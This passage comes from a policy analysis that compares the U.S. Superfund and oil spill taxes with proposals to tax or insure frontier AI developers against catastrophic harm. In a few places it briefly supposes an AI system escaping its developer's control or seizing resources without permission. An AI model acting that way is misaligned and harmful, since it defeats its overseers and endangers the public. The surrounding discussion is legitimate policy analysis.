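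Owners pay no annual premium for coverage from the new fund, according to the Michigan Underground Storage Tank Authority. Those with seven or fewer tanks pay the first $2,000 of each claim. This deductible gives them some reason to prevent leaks, but it is the same for old and new tanks. The board was mainly concerned with whether there would be money for cleanup, so the return to a flat charge doesn't refute the study of leaks.

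### Taxes on hazardous waste

State taxes on hazardous waste offer a different comparison, because a firm can pay less by producing less waste. In 1990, 31 states taxed the generation or management of hazardous waste. *The Effects of Hazardous Waste Taxes on Waste Generation and Disposal* (Sigman 1996) used plant-level data from 1987 to 1990 to study factories that cleaned metal with chlorinated solvents. The results suggested that a 10 per cent rise in the cost of incineration may reduce solvent waste by more than 10 per cent.

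The taxes themselves had only a small effect on the total. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effects of Hazardous Waste Taxes on Generation and Disposal* (Sigman 1992), found a small but observable reduction in solvent waste. The taxes also made firms more likely to burn or treat waste instead of burying it. Low taxes can have a small effect even when firms respond strongly to cost. For example, if a tax adds 2 per cent to the cost of disposal and the elasticity is −1.5, waste falls by 3 per cent.

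These results cover one kind of waste from one industrial process, and other firms may find it harder to cut back. They also provide little evidence about the federal chemical tax, which rewards a factory only for buying less of a taxed chemical, or of something made from one, not for producing less waste.

State waste taxes also affect where waste goes. Levinson (1997), in *NIMBY Taxes Matter*, combined data on waste shipments between states with data on each state's taxes and disposal capacity. States that receive a lot of waste are more likely to tax it, so a simple comparison could make high taxes appear to attract waste. Levinson used four methods to address this and concluded that the taxes significantly deterred shipments across state lines, which spread disposal more widely around the country.

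Moving waste does not in itself prevent pollution, though it can make the public safer or less safe, depending on which site receives it. A state that receives less waste after raising its tax may just have diverted it to neighbouring states. The federal taxes apply in every state, so firms cannot avoid them this way. Levinson's study therefore shows that firms take disposal costs into account, but not that a national tax on feedstocks or oil makes anyone handle dangerous material more carefully.

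### Why oil spills fell after 1990

The amount of oil spilled in American waters fell substantially after 1990, and observers often credit the Oil Pollution Act. But the tax started in the same year as the act's liability and double-hull rules, and the industry had just seen what the Exxon Valdez spill cost Exxon. A simple comparison of spills before and after 1990 therefore cannot separate the tax's effect from the others.

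Researchers can measure the effects of some of the other causes better. They can compare single-hulled and double-hulled tankers that sailed in the same waters in the same year, under the same law, though they still have to account for the double-hulled ships being newer and perhaps having better crews. They can measure the effect of inspections by comparing ports or periods in which the Coast Guard inspected more ships with those in which it inspected fewer. They can't measure the tax's effect by comparing ships in this way, because importers paid the same rate whichever ship they used.

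A difference in spill rates between taxed crude and untaxed oil-sands crude would be very weak evidence of the tax's effect. Much of the oil-sands crude arrives by pipeline, the spill risks are different, and refiners and importers paid the tax rather than pipeline companies or shipowners.

The lapse of the oil spill tax from 1995 to 2006 looks more useful as evidence, because liability and the double-hull rules stayed in force. However, owners were still replacing single-hulled tankers during those years, which could have reduced spills and hidden a slight increase caused by ending the tax. The fund also kept paying for emergency responses out of its balance. A quick response can limit the damage from a spill, but that benefit comes from having money available and does not show that the tax made anyone more careful.

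The expected effect is also too small to detect in spill records. In the early 1990s, when oil cost roughly $20 a barrel, a 5-cent tax was 0.25 per cent of the price. With a demand elasticity of −0.3, it would have reduced oil use, and perhaps the number of spills, by 0.075 per cent. Even if spills occurred independently and nothing else changed, detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would take about 14 million spills with the tax and another 14 million without it.

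## What the two funds suggest for a levy on frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a model might one day cause more damage than its developer could pay for, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. That would be the judgment-proof problem on a larger scale. One possible response is an industry tax paid into a fund, but no American law appears to impose such a tax on these developers yet. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) includes taxes on data centres, chips, layoffs and inheritances, but none of the 34 is labelled as a levy to compensate victims of an AI disaster.

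### Proposals for making developers pay

In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, first posted in 2019, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) proposed "AI guarantee schemes" modelled on the funds that repay depositors when a bank fails. They were worried about harm that nobody could have foreseen, because courts may not hold anyone liable for it. A victim could claim from the scheme instead of suing. The AI industry would fund the scheme in advance, and they leaned towards making participation compulsory so that it would not attract mainly the least reliable firms. They acknowledged that flat contributions are simple, transparent and cheap to run, but strongly preferred contributions based on risk, which discourage carelessness and which they expected firms to find fairer. They thought losses were very unlikely to drain such a scheme, but acknowledged that this could change.

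In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) suggested that the government insure developers against disasters too big for private insurers, and charge them a compulsory fee for each large training run, the long computation that produces a model. The government would survey experts, including the developers, about how likely a model of a given size is to cause a given disaster. To encourage honesty, it would reward answers that proved more common than the respondents had predicted. If the experts put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $100 million.

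Trout criticizes the fees that American nuclear plants paid for a similar government guarantee. The fees depended on a plant's maximum output, so the only way to pay less was to build a smaller plant. The AI plan could repeat this mistake because it would base the fee on computing power. Trout mentions individual fees but says little about how to use the survey to distinguish a careful developer from a careless one training a model of the same size.

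AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up money that they would lose if a defined disaster occurred, and developers would pay them each year for taking the risk. Developers with worse scores on a safety index, which nobody has built yet, would pay more.

Other plans would charge developers after the harm. *Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) proposes a plan based on Vermont's climate law that, despite its name, has little in common with the federal taxes. A state might, for example, add up what it had spent recovering from a wave of cyberattacks and bill the developers whose models had contributed. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making all the other developers cover whatever the responsible one could not pay. Their shares would depend on riskiness, which a formula might estimate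 from computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman hopes this would give developers a reason to watch one another. But those three inputs measure a developer's size and don't account for how careful it is.

New York has enacted an advance charge to fund oversight, not compensation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must pay a share of the state oversight office's costs or stop operating in the state. The governor has signed the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A draft of California's SB 1047 would also have let a state office charge fees and keep them in its own fund, according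 to the California Legislature's summary.

| Proposal | When firms pay | Does the charge depend on a firm's own risk? | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee schemes (Erdélyi and Erdélyi) | Before harm | Yes | Victims who cannot win in court |
| Government indemnity (Trout) | Before harm | Yes, at least in intention | Cover for disasters; fees could fund safety research |
| Catastrophe bonds (AI Frontiers) | Before harm | Yes | Losses from a defined disaster |
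| New York's assessment | Before harm | No | The oversight office |
| AI Superfund (Frazier) | After harm | It depends on the harm caused | Public recovery costs |
| Shared residual liability (Friedman) | After harm | Partly | Damages that the responsible firm cannot pay |

None of these proposals would collect a flat charge on frontier AI in advance and use it to pay for harm, as Congress did with chemicals and oil. The closest is a plan by the legal scholar Tracy Pearl, described by Erdélyi and Erdélyi, to tax each sale of a self-driving car, with both buyer and seller paying, and use the money to compensate people injured in crashes. No proposal in the table is modeled on the Superfund or oil spill taxes, so the lessons of those taxes for AI are inferences, except where one of these authors makes the same point.

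Most of the AI taxes before Congress have a different purpose from a cleanup levy, which would pay for accidents and attacks. Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would tax AI use. Fortune (2026) reports that the rate would rise with unemployment and the money would create jobs. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate) is formally an excise tax. According to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, companies would pay it in shares, giving the public half of the largest AI firms. Both bills are meant to spread the gains from AI and cushion its effect on workers.

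### Compute, tokens or revenue

The barrel is a convenient unit for taxing oil. Refineries already count barrels, hardly anyone can use crude oil without a refinery, and the amount of oil that could spill rises, very roughly, with the number of barrels. AI has no equally convenient unit. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI's benefits* finds it unclear whether governments could measure AI as an asset, as income or as economic activity.

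| Base | Can officials measure it? | How a firm could avoid the tax | Link to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrels and tons | Yes | Use an exemption | Loose |
| Training compute | Yes, if developers keep good records | Train abroad or more efficiently | Closest of the AI bases |
| Tokens | Yes, for paid services, with audits | Redefine the token or run models privately | Weak |
| Revenue | Yes, from company accounts | Bundle AI with other products | Weak |

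Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can generally do more damage. A compute tax would also cover models that a developer never sells, which a sales tax would miss. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, where regulators cannot see them.

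The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that this base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. At a rate of $10 million per 10²⁶ calculations, a developer that uses 3 × 10²⁶ calculations owes $30 million. If a better method later produces an equally capable model with a third of the calculations, the tax falls to $10 million while the danger stays the same. Trout's plan would multiply the count by an efficiency factor, here 3, which would restore the tax to $30 million. Barrels of oil can be measured directly, but a government agency would have to estimate the efficiency factor, and developers would have good reason to dispute the estimate.

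Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes. Providers already count them to bill customers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favour a token tax at the point of sale, which they think governments could enforce with existing systems for overseeing computing power. They propose audits in stages, starting with external checks on token counts and ending with inspections of the company's systems. But they identify unsolved technical problems at every stage.

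A token is a less stable unit to tax than a barrel of oil. Each developer decides how its models divide text into tokens, so it could reduce its tax by switching to longer ones without changing anything else. The number of tokens also has little to do with danger, since a bedtime story can take as many as instructions for making a poison.

A fixed tax per token would also raise the prices of cheap models by the largest percentage. The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a rate of just under 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. That would almost double the price of a service that charges 50 cents per million tokens but add only about 2 per cent to one that charges $25. If the expensive service uses a more powerful model, the tax would slightly encourage customers to choose it.

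Revenue is the easiest of the three to measure, because companies already have to account for it. It also rises with prices, whereas inflation eroded the chemical tax's fixed rates for decades. The main difficulty is deciding how much of a bundle's price is for AI, as when an office program includes an AI assistant at no extra charge. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A developer would pay a lot on a harmless but popular product and nothing on a dangerous model it had not yet released.

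A combination would probably work better than any single base. Computing power could determine which developers pay, and revenue could determine how much they pay. A minimum charge for each large training run could cover models that nobody sells. New York already uses both computing power and revenue to decide which developers its law covers. The levy would still be flat, because a developer could not reduce its bill by being more careful.

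### A handful of payers

Congress had to tax feedstocks instead of waste to keep the number of payers small. A levy on frontier AI developers would already have very few payers. AI Frontiers bases its estimates on five major developers, and Frazier counted four companies that together accounted for 45 large models in 2024.

A levy on five AI developers would be cheap to collect. The small number would also weaken the administrative case for charging everyone the same rate, since officials could afford to inspect every developer each year. Their risk ratings might be poor at first because nobody knows how to measure the risk well.

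Having few payers is a drawback for the fund. Superfund spreads the cost of a few failures over thousands of users of chemicals. If five developers paid equal shares of the levy and one went bankrupt after a disaster, the levy would lose a fifth of its revenue. The disaster might also frighten customers away from the other four just when the fund needed more money. AI Frontiers makes a related point about catastrophe bonds, which would probably lose money when AI shares fell.

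### A levy needs liability behind it

Both federal funds depend on liability to make solvent companies pay first. AI developers' liability for a catastrophe is much less settled, and states are considering opposite approaches.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) warns of failures too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. The campaign group's model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers that had helped build the model would be jointly and severally liable. These rules are much like CERCLA's, but the bill does not create a fund like Superfund or require insurance, so if the liable developers ran out of money, the victims would bear the remaining losses.

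A bill in Illinois, SB 3444, would instead limit developers' liability for harms of a similar size. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that, to qualify, a developer would have to show it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. If a state had both this law and a compensation fund, the fund might have to pay for accidents at companies that could afford to pay themselves. Michigan's old fuel-tank fund seems to have made owners less careful in a similar way. In a state with both, the levy itself would not cause the carelessness, but legislators might be more willing to shield developers if they knew a fund would pay the victims.

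Some of the proposals combine liability with insurance. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues for the nuclear industry's approach, in which the developer alone is liable, regardless of fault but up to a limit, and must carry insurance. Trout later recommended requiring insurance only for catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* uses the example of car insurance to argue that insurers judge risk accurately because their own money is at stake. A government that collects a flat levy has much less reason to find out which developers are dangerous.

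A levy could pay for losses that exceed developers' insurance coverage, as the oil fund pays for losses above a tanker owner's liability limit. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents.

### Tracing harm to a company

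To charge developers after a disaster, someone has to work out whose model was involved. Frazier concedes that it is "a big assumption" that anyone could trace a meaningful share of cyberattacks to advances in AI. An attacker might use one company's model to find a weakness and another's to write the code, or use a downloaded model that leaves no records for investigators.

An advantage of an advance levy is that the fund can pay even when nobody knows which company was responsible, as the oil fund does when the source of a spill is unknown.

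However, officials at an oil spill can at least see that the substance is oil. After a cyberattack or a disease outbreak, they may not know whether AI contributed at all. A fund for AI disasters would therefore need a rule about how much AI must have contributed. New York's definition of catastrophic risk requires a "material" contribution and excludes information that people could easily have found elsewhere. A fund could adopt a similar test, but victims could wait years while officials applied it.

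AI Frontiers discusses this trade-off between speed and accuracy for catastrophe bonds. Waiting for a court judgment would be accurate but slow. Paying automatically after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of a set amount of resources without permission, would be quick but might pay the wrong claims or miss real disasters. Paying once industry-wide AI losses passed a set total would avoid arguments about which company was at fault, but would also weaken each company's reason to be careful. The bonds could set money aside after a measurable event and release it once a court confirmed liability. A public fund would do better to pay for the emergency response immediately and settle compensation later, roughly as the oil fund does.

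### Foreign models and open weights

An American tax on training would miss models trained abroad, and might encourage developers to move training there. The original chemical tax had a similar gap for products made abroad from the listed chemicals. A tax on sales would handle foreign training better. Irwin and his co-authors favour token taxes partly because they apply where people use AI, wherever the provider hosts the model. New York's law similarly covers any model that a large developer makes, deploys or operates even partly in the state.

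A tax on sales would still miss products that foreign companies make with AI. An American software firm would pay the levy through the price of the AI it uses, while a foreign competitor could use untaxed AI and sell the finished software in the United States. Superfund's taxes miss foreign plastic car parts in the same way. At a rate of 1 per cent, the American firm's disadvantage would be slight, since AI is only one of its costs. Charging foreign and American developers the same rate would avoid the mistake that led to the petroleum tax dispute of 1987.

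Open-weight models are harder to tax. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone run the model on their own computers. The developer may make no sale, and nobody counts the tokens. Cuban would exempt open-source models and AI that people run on their own devices, to avoid holding back innovation. The fund could then have to cover harm from untaxed models, just as the oil fund had to cover spills of untaxed oil-sands crude. The gap could matter more for AI, since a developer cannot recall a published model or monitor how people use it.

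A charge on training would cover American developers of open-weight models, but not a foreign developer that published a model without doing any business in the United States. The Future of Life Institute's bill would hold developers liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes during the first five years after they release a model's weights. That liability could deter a company with American assets, but a court would struggle to collect from a company that had none. Harm from the latter's model would be the AI equivalent of an orphan site, and the risk of it is one of the better arguments for having a fund.

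### How far a 1 per cent levy would go

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's November report on the company's securities filing. A 1 per cent levy would therefore raise

0.01 × $17 billion = $170 million a quarter,

or $680 million a year. At that pace, matching the $9.6 billion in the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund would take

$9.6 billion / $680 million = 14 years,

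ignoring interest and any claims. The calculation also assumes steady revenue, which is unlikely, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue had been only $1.4 billion a year earlier. If it doubled again and stayed there, the fund would need seven years. More developers would also be paying. The last column of the table assumes an industry with five times Anthropic's revenue, an invented figure, because the larger technology companies earn most of their money from other products.

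| Size of loss | Years of a 1% levy on Anthropic | Years of a 1% levy on five times that revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, the property damage in New York's definition of catastrophic risk | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| $67 billion, paid for Deepwater Horizon | 99 | 20 |
| $125 billion, Hurricane Katrina | 184 | 37 |
| $16 trillion, the coronavirus pandemic in the United States | 23,500 | 4,700 |

Friedman uses Hurricane Katrina and the pandemic to show what an AI disaster might cost, since an attacker might use AI to disable infrastructure or spread a virus. A levy of this size could pay for a disaster costing a few billion dollars, but it would take decades to raise enough for another Katrina and would cover very little of a loss on the scale of the pandemic.

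Catastrophe bonds would provide cover sooner than a levy. AI Frontiers estimates that five developers paying about $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, because investors would want an annual return of 10 to 14 per cent. On the same terms, $680 million a year would buy roughly $4.9 billion to $6.8 billion of cover from the first day, if enough investors were willing. A levy raising the same amount each year would take 7 to 10 years to build up that much. But developers would have to pay for the bonds' cover every year, whereas a fund keeps its money when nothing goes wrong. There may also be too few investors, as AI Frontiers expects the market to reach only $3 billion to $5 billion within a few years.

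The largest developers might be able to pay for a medium-sized disaster themselves, as BP did. Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that OpenAI and Anthropic have each announced plans to sell shares to the public at valuations of about a trillion dollars. A company worth that much could in theory raise $125 billion, but its value depends on what investors expect it to earn, and those expectations might collapse if its own model caused a disaster. BP, by contrast, had oil fields and refineries that were still worth a great deal after the spill.

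No fund could compensate people for the worst outcomes. Kierans and colleagues compare AI with nuclear power because both could cause harm beyond any industry's ability to pay. Trout notes that even governments could not pay for the damage from risks to human existence. For such risks, a levy is useful only if it helps prevent the disaster. It could do this by paying for research or monitoring, or by making developers more careful, though a flat levy would do almost nothing to change how careful they are.

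### Arguments for a flat levy

The best reason to start with a flat rate is that nobody can yet calculate a proper risk-rated one. AI Frontiers observes that insurers need a stable record of past losses to set prices and that AI has none. If the chance of a $16 trillion disaster from one developer's models is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected harm is $16 billion a year, or about 24 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent pace. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $160 million, or about 0.2 per cent. Experts could reasonably disagree by that much, but a flat levy could begin next year even if they still do.

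A charge need not be precise to be useful. New York and California taxed hazardous waste in a few broad classes in the 1980s despite poor records. An AI levy could similarly give a discount to developers that passed an outside safety audit. Superfund's history also suggests that a temporary flat rate may become permanent, since its rates stayed flat even though Congress ordered a study of risk-based taxes in 1980. A law could set a date for the AI levy to become risk-rated, with a default discount that would apply if officials had not agreed on a better method by then. Such a law would be harder to ignore than a request for a study.

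A levy could also pay for help soon after an attack or accident. If an AI fund could spend on emergencies without waiting for Congress, as the oil fund can, it could pay for specialists before anyone had established who was to blame. They could restore a hospital's computers, for example, or find out how a model had escaped its developer's control. The fund would not need a huge balance for this, since $680 million a year is more than four times the oil fund's $150 million emergency allowance.

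In quieter years the money could improve knowledge of the risks. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one pilots and air crews use to report safety problems. It considers this the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on, because insurers cannot set prices without data on losses. A flat levy that paid for the database would help make a risk-rated charge possible later.

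The case for a special tax is stronger for emergencies than for routine work. Routine work does not need a trust fund, and New York already charges developers for oversight. Congress could also pay for an emergency team from general revenue, but officials may need money within days and Congress may take months to provide it.

### Arguments against a flat levy

A flat levy would give developers no reason to spend more on safety. American officials defended the Superfund tax by saying that it only had to raise money and that liability would make companies careful. Supporters of a flat AI levy can say the same, but the argument is weaker for AI because developers could not pay the damages from the largest disasters, and some states may limit their liability further. Friedman adds that developers are racing to release products first and fear falling behind if they slow down for safety. If Congress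 chose a flat levy, it would need safety rules, compulsory insurance or both to make developers more careful.

Careful developers would also help pay for the mistakes of careless ones. A 1 per cent levy would be a small burden, and developers could pass much of it on to customers if all their competitors paid too. But customers might switch to untaxed open-weight models, which would limit how much developers could raise prices. Ramzanali notes that the leading specialist AI companies are not yet profitable. Fortune reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, so a levy of $170 million that it could not pass on would have increased that loss by 30 per cent. A discount for audited safety measures would reduce the unfairness to careful developers and give developers a reason to adopt the measures.

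Some critics object to any special tax on AI. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, opposes a tax on computing power on economic grounds, and the Tax Policy Center warns that a tax large enough to slow AI would reduce growth and productivity. These objections apply more strongly to taxes meant to replace workers' lost income than to a 1 per cent levy, which would barely slow AI. For the same reason, the levy is unlikely to prevent disasters by reducing the use of AI.

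The last danger is political. If the fund's balance grows for years without a catastrophe, Congress could let the levy lapse, as it did with the oil spill tax, or use the receipts to replace ordinary spending, as it did with Superfund. It could also spread the money over unrelated purposes. A bill by Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Thomson Reuters reports that the expected $1.76 billion a year could go to public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste sites and infrastructure. Each may deserve the money, but a fund with so many claims on it might have little left when a disaster happens.

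Congress could guard against this in the law creating the levy. It could limit the fund to responding to AI incidents, compensating victims and monitoring risk, and let officials spend a fixed amount each year without a further vote. It could also link the levy to the fund's balance instead of giving it an expiry date. Trout recommends an expiry date for the indemnity programme so that Congress would have to revisit it as knowledge improved, but a compulsory review would achieve much of that without cutting off the money if Congress failed to act. None of these rules would bind a later Congress, which could still repeal the levy or cut other AI safety spending by the amount it raised.
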